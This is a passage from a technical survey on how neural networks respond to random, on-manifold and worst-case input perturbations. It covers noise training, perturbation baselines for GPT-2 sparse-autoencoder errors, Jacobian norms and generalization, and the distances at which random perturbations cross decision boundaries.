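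For networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, He and colleagues have experiments instead of a theorem. They trained networks with one, three and five hidden layers on data with between one and ten normal directions, and measured the mean squared change in output when an input moves off the subspace. It fell roughly as

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2 N^\beta},$$

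with β between 0.33 and 0.46, whereas the bound for linear networks corresponds to β = 1. The number of normal directions made no clear difference. If β = 0.4, a tenfold reduction requires about 316 times as many examples, compared with ten times as many for a linear network. These were small synthetic problems, with a smooth target and at most ten normal directions, so the exponent may not carry over to images with thousands.

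Normal noise leaves the labels correct, because on flat data the noisy point is still closest to the clean point it came from. Training with it in effect makes the network give the same output at every point above a given place on the manifold. Isotropic noise also has a tangent part, which moves the input along the manifold while its label stays the same. He and colleagues point out that this part acts like a label error proportional to σ. More isotropic noise therefore makes the network more stable in normal directions but less accurate on the manifold. On a curved manifold, noise longer than the reach can also move two inputs with different labels to the same place.

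### Noise that stays on the surface

If the tangent response is what matters, one can instead perturb inputs along the manifold. Jacobsen and colleagues tested this as a way to train networks, using six surfaces in three-dimensional space. On each surface they trained a small network on a given function, usually from 200 points, and compared four kinds of noise. Ambient noise is isotropic, tangent noise is the part of that noise tangent to the surface, geodesic noise bends the tangent part to follow the surface, and Brownian noise takes many small random steps along the surface.

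The table gives the mean squared error relative to training without noise, with the standard error over five runs. For each kind of noise, Jacobsen and colleagues report the result at the noise level that worked best.

| Surface | Ambient | Tangent | Geodesic | Brownian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 0.91 ± 0.10 | 0.98 ± 0.14 | 1.00 ± 0.16 | 1.00 ± 0.16 |
| Squeezed sphere | 1.01 ± 0.15 | 0.94 ± 0.17 | 1.01 ± 0.16 | 0.96 ± 0.18 |
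| Deformed sphere | 1.08 ± 0.26 | 1.10 ± 0.23 | 1.00 ± 0.25 | 0.92 ± 0.23 |
| Thick ring | 0.99 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0.09 | 0.99 ± 0.08 | 0.98 ± 0.09 |
| Thin ring | 1.24 ± 0.24 | 1.13 ± 0.24 | 1.10 ± 0.21 | 1.13 ± 0.18 |
| Swiss roll | 1.00 ± 0.19 | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.47 ± 0.06 | 0.46 ± 0.06 |

The only clear difference is on the Swiss roll, a sheet rolled up so that its layers lie close together. Geodesic and Brownian noise halved the error there, while the best level of ambient noise was no better than adding no noise. The differences on the deformed sphere are well within the standard errors, though Jacobsen and colleagues also count that surface as evidence for noise that follows the surface. They did find that geodesic and Brownian noise worked over a wider range of noise levels than ambient noise did.

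These experiments use d = 2 and D = 3, so they reveal little about images. In these dimensions, two thirds of the energy of ambient noise is tangent to the manifold. At the same σ, ambient noise has the same tangent part as tangent noise, plus one normal component. On the Swiss roll, this component can push a point toward the next layer, where the correct output is different. The experiment shows that ambient noise can cause trouble when a manifold folds back close to itself, which depends on the manifold's reach rather than on d/D.

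Jacobsen and colleagues expect the differences to be larger in high dimensions, where Gaussian noise is almost entirely normal to the manifold, but this doesn't follow from the results on the Swiss roll. If we placed the same roll in 3,072-dimensional space by adding 3,069 coordinates that are always zero, the component of the noise toward the next layer would still have standard deviation σ, so noisy points would be just as likely as before to end up nearer the wrong layer. The extra noise components would penalize sensitivity in the 3,069 new directions. Tangent noise penalizes only the tangent part of the gradient, so a network trained with it could remain very sensitive to speckle.

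Hua and colleagues made a comparison in which d is probably much smaller than D. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model that represents each word or word fragment as a vector, and added noise to those vectors. BERT's large version uses 1,024 numbers per vector, and they cite an estimate that the local intrinsic dimension is usually below 10. To generate noise along the manifold, they found each vector's ten nearest neighbours and moved the vector by random amounts along the directions to them.

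They report average scores over 25 training runs on four language tasks:

| Task | No noise | Isotropic noise | Noise toward neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | 70.1 | 70.6 | 73.1 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 60.5 | 60.2 | 61.6 |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 89.4 | 89.3 | 90.1 |
| MRPC (is one sentence a paraphrase of another?), accuracy | 87.6 | 88.0 | 87.4 |

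Noise toward neighbours did better than isotropic noise on three tasks, by about three to five standard errors, but slightly worse on MRPC accuracy. When Hua and colleagues explicitly penalized the change in output at every layer, most of this advantage disappeared. The RTE scores were then 73.3 with isotropic noise and 74.3 with noise toward neighbours, and the scores on CoLA and STS-B differed by only 0.1.

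The direction of the noise may not be the only reason for the difference, because Hua and colleagues tuned the strength of the neighbour noise for each task. It is also debatable whether word vectors form a surface, since a vocabulary is a finite list. A step toward a neighbour is perhaps best understood as partly replacing a word with a similar one. Still, the comparison suggests that the directions the noise covers can matter when d is much smaller than D.

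### Choosing a baseline for language-model activations

Random vectors also serve as a baseline for judging whether another perturbation is unusually harmful. In one case from research on the internals of language models, changing the baseline reversed the conclusion.

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at an intermediate point. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, the main activation has 768 numbers for each word or word fragment. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation as a sum of a few "features", which are directions that researchers hope correspond to meaningful concepts. The difference between the activation and this sum is the reconstruction error.

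In March 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2's activations with sparse autoencoders' reconstructions of them. He measured the change in the model's next-word predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. For comparison, he also tried random points at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, which suggested that sparse autoencoders lose something especially important to the model.

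Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with a different baseline. They drew pairs of random vectors from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and perturbed activations in the direction of the difference between the two vectors. Averaged over about two million words and word fragments, this covariance-matched noise changed the predictions much more than isotropic noise of the same length. Reconstruction errors generally had about the same effect as the matched noise, so they no longer looked anomalous. The agreement was close at layer 6, the layer they studied most, but varied considerably between layers.

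To see why the baseline matters so much, let $s_i$ be the squared sensitivity along the i-th principal direction of the activations, λ_i the variance of the activations in that direction, and n the number of directions. For small perturbations of length one, the mean squared response is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n s_i \;\;\text{(isotropic)}, \qquad \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i s_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i} \;\;\text{(covariance-matched, approximately)}.$$

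The first is a plain average of the sensitivities. The second gives more weight to directions where activations vary more. If the model is also more sensitive in those directions, the matched response is larger.

For example, suppose that 50 of the 768 directions contain 90% of the variance and have a squared sensitivity of 10, while the other 718 have a squared sensitivity of 1. The mean squared response is then 1.6 for isotropic noise and 9.1 for matched noise. A reconstruction error that pointed in the same directions as ordinary differences between activations would look 5.7 times as harmful as isotropic noise, even though there would be nothing unusual about it. (For small perturbations the KL divergence also grows with the square of the length, so the same argument applies to it.)

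Isotropic noise made the errors look bad for the same reason it can make a network look robust. Most of the noise's energy is in directions where the data hardly vary. If the network hardly responds to those directions, almost any realistic perturbation of the same length will have a larger effect. Gurnee himself had suggested this as a possible explanation.

The same correction weakens an earlier argument for sparse autoencoders. Jack Lindsey had found that perturbations along feature directions affect a model's output more than random perturbations do, which seemed to show that the features matter to the model's computation. Lee and Heimersheim found that every type of feature they tried had a larger effect than isotropic noise. Some types had a larger effect than covariance-matched noise and others a smaller one, depending on how the autoencoder was trained and how many features it used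 per activation.

### Subtracting the original activation

Matching the covariance was not enough to make the comparison fair. In earlier work, Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had used Gaussian vectors with the right mean and covariance, but they perturbed each activation *toward* such a vector. The direction of the perturbation was the random vector minus the original activation, so every step also removed part of the original. Lee and Heimersheim found that directions that include this subtraction change the predictions more than those without it.

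The subtraction had also distorted a comparison between real and random activations. Moving toward another real activation had a larger effect than moving toward a random vector with the same covariance. This suggested that real activations have structure beyond their covariance. But when Lee and Heimersheim used the difference between two unrelated real activations instead, the effect was almost the same as for the difference between two random vectors. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that GPT-2 is more sensitive to perturbations toward activations the model itself generates than to random directions. Because these perturbations also move toward a target, the same criticism may apply.

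All these comparisons concern average effects. Lee and Heimersheim note that for individual activations, it was less clear that either kind of difference changes the predictions more than isotropic noise does. Reconstruction errors are systematic, even if on average they are no more harmful than other changes of the same size in the directions where activations vary. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* finds that a linear formula can predict about half of the error vector, and more than 90% of its length, from the original activation.

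### The size of the perturbation

Lee and Heimersheim also varied the length of the perturbation from 0 to 101. For comparison, the average distance between two real activations at layer 6 is about 82. The predictions typically changed very little when the perturbation was short, and beyond this plateau the KL divergence rose roughly in proportion to the length. Someone who tested only short perturbations would miss this rise and conclude that the model is robust.

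The length can even affect which perturbation looks worse. For ordinary sparse autoencoders, moving in the direction of the reconstruction error had about the same effect as covariance-matched noise at all lengths. End-to-end autoencoders learn to preserve the model's predictions (and, in one variant, the activations in later layers) instead of the activation itself. Moving in the direction of their errors had little effect up to a length of about 50, after which the effect rose sharply. The Jacobian at the original activation describes only the response to small perturbations, so one can't infer the response to large noise from it.

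### Covariance-matched noise for images

The same baseline is easy to construct for images because it requires only the covariance of the dataset, not an estimate of the tangent space. If D = 3,072 and the variances of the data fall as 1/i², matched noise puts 98% of its energy in the 26 directions with the most variance, compared with 0.85% for isotropic noise. If the variances fall as 1/i, which is closer to the spectrum of photographs, matched noise puts 45% of its energy there.

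These 26 directions, however, describe variation across the whole dataset rather than near one image, so they are not the tangent space. Covariance-matched noise is entirely tangent to a flat manifold, but much of it can be normal to a curved one. The curve (sin t, sin 2t, …, sin 100t) is an extreme case. Its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so covariance-matched noise is isotropic, and on average only 1% of its energy lies along the curve.

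## What does the correlation between Jacobian norm and generalization measure?

Trained networks whose outputs respond less to small changes in a test image usually have a smaller drop in accuracy from training data to new data. This correlation doesn't show that sensitivity to random noise causes errors. In the ordinary classifiers researchers have measured, most of the Jacobian norm comes from directions normal to the data manifold, whereas errors on clean images depend only on the network's outputs on the manifold.

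### The original finding

Novak and colleagues wanted to explain why large networks often generalize better than small ones, even though large networks can fit many more functions. On CIFAR-10, their best network had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the training set. They looked for a measure of complexity that depends on how a trained network behaves near data rather than on how many parameters it has.

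The correlation is between the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the class probabilities, averaged over the test images, and the generalization gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. Computing the norm requires no labels.

In their largest experiment, they trained 335,671 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using only the central 24×24 pixels of each image, so D was 1,728. The networks had 2 to 65 layers and 1 to 65,536 units per layer. The activation function, optimizer, learning rate and scale of the initial weights also varied. For CIFAR-10, they kept 2,160 networks that classified every training image correctly, so differences in the generalization gap among them are differences in test accuracy. Smaller experiments added MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In scatter plots for all four datasets, networks with a larger Jacobian norm have a larger gap.

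They also compared pairs of networks that differed in one setting. The gap and the norm were both smaller with:

- true labels than with random labels
- randomly shifted and flipped training images than with the originals
- ReLU units than with units whose output levels off at 0 and 1
- small batches of training images than with the full training set at every step

Two of these comparisons are confounded. L-BFGS was the only optimizer that used the full training set, so that comparison changed the optimizer as well as the batch size. Few networks reached perfect training accuracy on shifted and flipped images. Lower training accuracy by itself shrinks the gap between training and test accuracy, so Novak and colleagues checked that test accuracy also rose.

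In all these comparisons, as in the experiment with ellipses through input space, the norm sums over all D directions. Novak and colleagues also used a measure that follows the manifold. They shifted each test image sideways in small steps and counted how often hidden units switched from one linear piece to another. This count depends strongly on the number of units, so it didn't predict the generalization gap across networks of different sizes. It also records how often the slope changes, which is weak evidence of how steep the slope is.

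### The same test error with any norm

Sensitivity in normal directions can't by itself determine the error on clean test data. If we add to a network's output a function that is zero on the manifold but steep in the normal directions, the Jacobian norm can become as large as we like. The outputs for clean images stay the same, so the test error does too.

On the unit circle in three-dimensional space, $c(x^2+y^2-1)$ is such a function. Its gradient at (0.6, 0.8, 0) is (1.2c, 1.6c, 0), which points straight out from the centre and has length 2c. If we add this function to one with J = (−4, 3, 0), the norm rises from 5 to about 21 for c = 10 and to about 200 for c = 100. The tangent share α falls from 100% to 6% for c = 10 and to 0.06% for c = 100.

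This also works for the norm that Novak and colleagues used. If we add the function to the raw score of one class, the class probabilities on the manifold don't change, but their derivatives in the normal direction grow in proportion to c. (The only exception is a network that is completely certain of its answer, with probabilities of exactly 0 and 1.)

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves a related result about explanation maps, the kind of picture that Bordt and colleagues studied. For any classifier, there is another with the same training, validation and test error whose explanation maps can be manipulated arbitrarily. Experiments with several explanation methods, architectures and datasets confirmed that networks can be changed off the manifold in this way in practice.

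### Data scattered around the manifold

Real images may lie near the manifold instead of exactly on it, for example because a camera sensor adds a little noise. The added function then changes the outputs for real images, so making it too steep would increase test error.

The linear regression with classes at −5 and +5 shows how loose this limit is. Its tangent weights have length 0.2 and its outputs are −1 and +1. Suppose the data scatter with standard deviation 0.01 in every normal direction, and we add normal weights of length c. The output for a real input changes by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation 0.01c, and the label changes only if the output moves by more than 1 toward the other class. With c = 25, this happens to about one input in 30,000, although the norm is 125 times its value without the normal weights. With c = 100, it happens to 16% of inputs.

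When the data scatter only slightly off the manifold, the Jacobian norm can therefore vary widely while test error hardly changes. Training does little to narrow that range, because gradient descent is very slow in directions where the data vary so little.

Even this limit would not apply to rapid ripples. If u is a normal coordinate, the function 0.1 sin(10,000u) never changes the output by more than 0.1, but its slope at u = 0 is 1,000. However, ripples could also run along the manifold, so they show only that a derivative at one point predicts outputs elsewhere poorly. There is no obvious reason for training to produce ripples, whereas leftover initial weights produce the kind of linear function in the regression example.

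The correlation must therefore come from the kinds of networks that training tends to produce.

### Confidence in the class probabilities

When a network is nearly certain of its answer, small changes in the raw scores hardly affect the class probabilities. With two classes, let p be the probability of one class and g the gradient of the difference between the two raw scores. The two probabilities have gradients p(1−p)g and −p(1−p)g, so

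$$\|J\|_F = \sqrt{2}\;p(1-p)\,\|g\|.$$

For the same g, the Jacobian norm is about 250 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.999, so its average over a test set mostly measures how many images the network is unsure about.

Suppose that g has length 1 at every test image, and that the network outputs p = 0.999 for 90% of the images and p = 0.5 for the other 10%. The average Jacobian norm is then 0.037. If the network misclassifies half of the images with p = 0.5, its error is about 5%. A second network with the same g, but with p = 0.5 for 20% of the images, has an average norm of 0.072 and an error of about 10%. The norm and the error both roughly double, even though the raw scores are no steeper.

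Novak and colleagues derive a similar formula for many classes, assuming that the gradients of the raw scores have about the same length everywhere. In their results for individual images, those with the largest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. The formula explains these small norms, because the norm is small when the network is confident, even if its prediction is wrong.

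Confidence may also explain why they found the Jacobian of the raw scores less predictive. Multiplying the final layer's weights by three doesn't change the network's decisions, but it triples the gradient of the raw scores. If the two scores initially differ by 2, the Jacobian norm of the probabilities falls by a factor of 14, because the predicted class's probability rises from 0.88 to 0.998.

### Causes that affect all directions at once

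A common cause could also make the norm and the gap rise together. The Jacobian of a network whose first layer has weights W is J = AW, where A comes from the later layers. Doubling every entry of A or W doubles both the tangent and normal parts of J and leaves α unchanged. Novak and colleagues varied the initial weights from half to eight times their usual scale. If large initial weights also make a network generalize worse, the norm will correlate with the gap even if sensitivity in the normal directions doesn't worsen generalization.

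*Why neural networks find simple solutions* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2022) identifies several such causes. It defines a network's geometric complexity as the squared Frobenius norm of its raw-score Jacobian, averaged over the training images. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, this quantity fell when training penalized large weights or regions of parameter space where the loss is steep. It also fell with higher learning rates and smaller batches, while test accuracy rose, even though all the networks in that comparison had zero training loss.

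They explain this by the finite step size of gradient descent, which favours parameters where the loss is not steep. Under certain conditions, this also keeps the outputs from depending steeply on the parameters. The effect reaches the input Jacobian through the first layer. If $a$ is the row of $A$ for one output, the derivative of that output with respect to $W$ is $a^\top x^\top$, and its derivative with respect to the input is $aW$. Pressure to reduce the norm of $a$ therefore shrinks both derivatives, without distinguishing tangent from normal directions.

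Some causes affect the tangent and normal parts of the Jacobian norm differently. In experiments by Srinivas and colleagues, gradient penalties and input noise at first reduced mainly the response to perturbations normal to the data manifold. Shared causes can explain why both parts correlate with generalization, but they need not change both in equal proportion.

### Sensitivity along the manifold and the margin bound

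A third possibility is that the tangent part of the norm causes the errors. If the output changes quickly along the manifold, the network can label a test image differently from a nearby training image.

Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, turn this idea into a bound. Let γ be the margin, the distance from a training image to the decision boundary, and let o be the smallest difference between the output for the correct class and the output for any other class, divided by √2. (They multiply by √2, apparently by mistake, which makes their bound on the margin too large by a factor of two.) On the way to the boundary, o must fall to zero. It can't fall faster than the spectral norm $\|J\|_2$, which is the largest singular value of J, so

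$$\gamma \ge \frac{o}{\max \|J\|_2},$$

where the maximum is over inputs within a distance γ of the training image.

The second step is to cover the manifold with balls of radius γ/2. If every training image has a margin of more than γ, the network gives the same label to all the data in a ball as to a training image in that ball. With N training images and K classes, the generalization gap is, with probability at least 1−δ, at most

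$$\sqrt{\frac{K \ln 2 \cdot 2^{d+1}\, C^d}{\gamma^d N}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where C is a constant that depends on the manifold.

The input dimension D does not appear in the bound, but d appears as an exponent. With d = 26, halving the margin can multiply the number of balls by up to 67 million. For ten classes and 50,000 training images, the first term is below 1 only if no more than about 3,600 balls are needed. The bound supports the idea that a small Jacobian helps generalization, but it is of little use for predicting the generalization gap on real photographs.

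The argument doesn't need the full Jacobian. Sokolić and colleagues also give a version that measures distance along the manifold. The path from a training image to the decision boundary then stays on the manifold, so its velocity is always a tangent vector, and J acts only on that vector. They next replace the response by the full norm $\|J\|_2$, which is valid but wasteful. Keeping the projection gives

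$$\|f(x')-f(x)\| \le \max \|JP_T\|_2 \; \ell(x,x'),$$

where ℓ is the length of the shortest path along the manifold and the maximum is over points on that path. The rest of the proof goes through unchanged. Adding a function that is steep only across the manifold makes the published bound looser but doesn't affect this one.

The version with straight-line distances does use points off the manifold, because a straight line between two points on a curved surface leaves the surface, but even then only the network's response along that line matters.

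In one of their experiments, the relation between the Jacobian norm and test accuracy depended on which images they used to measure the norm. They trained networks with two to five layers on 5,000 MNIST digits, keeping each unit's weight vector at a fixed length. Deeper networks had higher test accuracy. The largest spectral norm over the training images fell with depth, but the largest over the test images rose. This doesn't directly contradict Novak and colleagues, because they averaged over test images, and a single unusual image can determine a maximum.

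### What a split norm would show

The explanations make different predictions about $\|JP_T\|_F$ and $\|JP_N\|_F$, the tangent and normal parts of the norm.

| Explanation | Tangent part | Normal part | Tangent share α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent sensitivity causes errors | rises with the gap | unrelated to the gap once the tangent part is held fixed | rises with the gap if the normal part is constant |
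| Shared scale of weights | rises with the gap | rises with the gap | about constant |
| Confidence | rises with the gap | rises with the gap | constant for two classes |

Weight scale and confidence give the same pattern in the table, but we can tell them apart. The correlations should weaken when we use the raw scores if confidence is responsible, and among networks with weights of similar size if weight scale is responsible.

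The tangent part could drive the correlation even if it is a small share of the norm, but a small share limits how much it can change the norm. Suppose α is 10% in one network and the normal part is the same in all networks. For another network to have ten times the squared norm, its tangent part would have to be 91 times as large, and its α would be 91%. If α stayed near 10% across networks with very different norms, the tangent part alone could not explain the differences in norm.

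*A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) describes a way to measure both quantities without computing a tangent space. The variance of the output under small Gaussian noise estimates the full squared Jacobian norm. The variance under random data augmentation, such as small shifts, estimates the norm along the manifold, provided the augmented images stay on it. This second estimate covers only the directions that the augmentation produces.

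No published study seems to split the Jacobian norm and correlate each part with generalization. The closest evidence comes from studies that compare smooth deformations of images with random noise.

### Deformations and noise

Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, deformed images as if they were printed on a rubber sheet with fixed edges, moving pixels by about one pixel width. In their main comparison, eight random numbers determine each deformation. They divided the squared change in output by the squared change under random noise of the same length:

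$$R = \frac{\text{mean squared response to deformation}}{\text{mean squared response to noise}}.$$

(They mostly used medians instead of means.) Such deformations lie roughly along the manifold, and random noise is mostly normal to it.

Before training, R was close to 1. After training, it was typically between 0.01 and 0.1 for modern convolutional networks. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, R had a correlation of 0.97 with test error. The error was approximately 0.2√R, so an R of 0.01 corresponds to an error of about 2%, and an R of 0.1 to about 6%. The response to deformation alone did not correlate strongly with the error.

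In *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*, Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022) examined networks' responses to deformations and to noise separately. They divided each response by the mean squared difference between the outputs for two test images, which removes the overall scale of the output. Networks that responded more to deformations had higher test error, as expected if tangent sensitivity causes errors. But networks that responded more to noise had lower test error. Both correlations persisted when the researchers added noise to the training images, so neither depends on the data lying exactly on a thin surface.

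Their explanation is pooling, in which a network combines the activity of neighbouring units. Pooling makes the exact position of a feature matter less, which lowers the response to deformations. It would also average out random noise if ReLU units didn't set negative values to zero first. Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation 1 has a mean of 0.40 after a ReLU. Averaging over more units doesn't reduce that mean, so pooling raises the response to noise.

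The result for noise appears to contradict Novak and colleagues, but the experiments differ in several ways. Novak and colleagues compared fully connected networks, whereas Tomasini and colleagues compared different architectures, which vary in how much they pool. Tomasini and colleagues also used much larger noise than the infinitesimal noise that a Jacobian describes. Dividing by the scale of the output removes one of the shared causes that could produce the original correlation. Petrini and colleagues found that R increased during training in a fully connected network, so results for convolutional networks may not apply to the networks that Novak and colleagues studied.

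These experiments also cover only tangent directions that shouldn't affect the label, so a low R doesn't imply that the whole tangent part is small.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) further supports the tangent explanation. It reports that robustness to worst-case perturbations within the manifold is clearly related to generalization. But part of this relation is true by definition, because a misclassified image on the manifold is an error on plausible data.

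### Later measures based on the Jacobian

Dherin and colleagues trained networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10. As width grew, test loss rose and then fell again, and geometric complexity followed the same curve. But when they plotted complexity against test loss, the curve was roughly U-shaped. The lowest complexity did not go with the lowest loss, which makes sense because a network whose outputs hardly vary can't separate the classes.

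They also found that geometric complexity fell as they gave more training images wrong labels, whereas Novak and colleagues found a larger Jacobian norm with random labels. One possible reason is that Novak and colleagues kept only networks that had fitted every random label, and fitting them all forces the output to change sharply between similar images. Wrong labels that a network hasn't fitted needn't have this effect.

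*A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity* (Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo, 2024) derives a bound that grows with geometric complexity after adjusting for the margin. The adjustment matters because multiplying all raw scores by a constant changes the norm without changing any decision. The paper tests the bound on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with original and random labels. The bound still uses all D input directions, so adding a function that is steep only in directions perpendicular to the manifold would raise it without changing the test error.

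A related measure did less well in a competition to predict which networks generalize best. *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks* (2020) combines the margin with the Jacobian of the output with respect to the hidden layers. The measure scored from 0.15 to 18.23 across the six reported sets of results, so a Jacobian measure that works in one setting may be almost useless in another.

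### Lowering the norm on purpose

Adding a penalty on the Jacobian norm during training can test whether reducing the norm improves generalization, which a correlation can't show. Sokolić and colleagues added the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian at the training images to the loss of a convolutional network. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60.9% to 66.2% with 2,500 training images, and from 87.4% to 89.0% with 50,000.

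The ImageNet experiments used a less compute-intensive penalty on derivatives with respect to hidden layers. Without data augmentation, the generalization gap fell from 61.5 to 23.8 percentage points. Most of this came from a 30.3-point drop in training accuracy, while test accuracy rose by 7.4 points. The reduction in the gap can therefore be much larger than the improvement on new images.

With random crops and colour changes added to the training images, the penalty raised test accuracy by only 0.8 points. Crops and colour changes mostly move images along the manifold, so augmentation may already have reduced the harmful tangent sensitivity. But augmentation also gives the network more varied images to learn from, which would reduce the need for any penalty.

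A more direct test would penalize $\|JP_T\|_F$ in one set of networks and $\|JP_N\|_F$ in another. If only tangent sensitivity causes errors, the normal penalty should lower the full norm substantially but leave test accuracy about the same. The tangent penalty should raise accuracy at moderate strength and lower it when it is stronger, because the network has to respond to the tangent directions that separate the classes.

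## Why must random noise be so much larger than a worst-case perturbation?

Random noise must be much larger than a worst-case perturbation to reach the decision boundary because very little of it points toward the boundary. A worst-case perturbation points in the direction of the shortest path to the boundary, while a random vector in D dimensions typically has only about 1/√D of its length along any given direction. This explains most of the difference in size, whether or not the data lie near a manifold.

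### One direction among D

For a linear classifier with two classes, let g be the gradient of the difference between the two raw scores. The worst-case perturbation is parallel to g and reaches the boundary at length ρ. A step at an angle θ to g moves only |cos θ| times as far toward the boundary per unit length, so it needs a length of ρ/|cos θ|.

For a random direction, cos²θ is the fraction of its squared length that lies along one of D perpendicular directions, which is 1/D on average. With D = 3,072, |cos θ| is typically around 1/55. Half of all random lines through x reach the boundary within 82ρ, but the mean distance is infinite because some lines run almost parallel to the boundary.

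In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) avoid the infinite mean by fixing an error rate. They ask how long random vectors can be before more than a given fraction of them change the decision. For linear classifiers, they prove that this length is proportional to ρ√D. If the fraction is 1%, the length is about ρ√D/2.33, or 24ρ for D = 3,072.

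Their running example is a set of square images, each with one vertical or one horizontal line. All pixels are slightly brighter in the vertical class and slightly darker in the horizontal class, so a linear classifier that adds up the pixels makes no errors. If the images are 28×28 and the brightness shift is 0.0036, each image is only 0.1 from the decision boundary, and a uniform brightness change too faint to see will move it across. Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of 0.043 per pixel, which gives it a total length of 1.2, to cause a 1% error rate.

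The direction of g doesn't affect how often isotropic noise changes the decision. In the circle example, the tangent gradient (−4, 3, 0) and the normal gradient (0, 0, 5) both have length 5. If both scores equal 1 at that point, both boundaries are 0.2 away, so the noise changes the two decisions equally often.

### The worst case within a random subspace

*Robustness of classifiers*, a 2016 paper by Fawzi and colleagues, covers the cases between random and worst-case perturbations. They draw a random m-dimensional subspace S and look for the shortest perturbation in S that changes the decision. Setting m = 1 gives random noise, and m = D gives the ordinary worst case.

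For a linear boundary, the best direction within S is the projection $P_S g$, and the shortest perturbation has length

$$\rho_S = \rho\,\frac{\|g\|}{\|P_S g\|}.$$

A random subspace captures about a fraction m/D of the energy of g, so $\rho_S$ is about $\rho\sqrt{D/m}$. Their Theorem 1 makes this precise for a linear classifier with L classes. With probability at least 1−2(L+1)δ,

$$\sqrt{\zeta_1}\,\sqrt{\frac{D}{m}}\;\rho \;\le\; \rho_S \;\le\; \sqrt{\zeta_2}\,\sqrt{\frac{D}{m}}\;\rho,$$

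where ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and δ but not on D. (The proof uses the concentration lemma that also bounds the tangent fraction of noise.) With ten classes, m = 250 and δ = 0.005, the guarantee holds with probability 89% and puts $\rho_S$ between 13% below and 19% above $\rho\sqrt{D/m}$.

Even a small subspace can contain a fairly short adversarial perturbation, because the required length grows only as the square root of the total number of dimensions divided by the number searched. Someone who can search 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the worst case. For an ImageNet photograph, a perturbation in a typical random direction would have to be several hundred times as long as the worst case.

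### Curved boundaries

The boundary of a neural network isn't flat. To see how curved it can be before the result fails, consider a perturbation of length $\rho\sqrt{D/m}$ that just reaches a flat boundary at distance ρ. Nearly all of that length is parallel to the boundary. Over a parallel distance t, a boundary with radius of curvature R bends by about t²/(2R). Setting t to the perturbation's length gives ρ²D/(2mR), which is small compared with ρ only if ρ/R is small compared with m/D.

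Fawzi and colleagues prove a result with the same dependence. They define R as the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary at every point and on both sides. If

$$\frac{\rho}{R} \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\,\frac{m}{D}$$

for every class whose boundary is close enough to matter, using that class's own ρ and R, then the linear bounds still hold after multiplying the lower one by 0.875 and the upper one by 1.45. The probability of failure is about twice as high.

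This condition is much stricter when m is small. For D = 3,072, m = 250 and δ = 0.05, R must be at least about 80ρ. For a single random direction (m = 1), ζ₂ is over 1,000 and R must be at least 17 million times ρ, because the proof must cover directions almost parallel to the boundary. The theorem is therefore much more informative about subspaces with many dimensions than about ordinary random noise.

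For real networks, they plotted two-dimensional slices, each containing the worst-case perturbation and a random direction. They didn't measure R, which would require checking the whole boundary. In the slices, the boundary was nearly straight except at junctions where a third class begins. The curvature there would satisfy the condition for m as small as D/1,000, but the boundary could bend more in directions the slices don't include.

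### Measurements on networks

Fawzi and colleagues also tested the prediction on 1,000 images per network. The table gives the measured ratio $\rho_S/\rho$ divided by the predicted $\sqrt{D/m}$, with the standard deviation across images.

| Network | m = D/4 | m = D/16 | m = D/36 | m = D/64 | m = D/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
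| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.06 ± 0.14 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.03 ± 0.06 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The averages are all within 10% of the prediction. A linear boundary would produce the large spread for MNIST. With D = 784, the smallest subspace has only about 8 dimensions, and choosing it at random is enough to give a standard deviation of about 0.33. For ImageNet, the smallest subspace has about 1,500 dimensions and the random choice would contribute only 0.02, so the measured 0.06 to 0.08 must have another source, such as curvature or an imperfect search.

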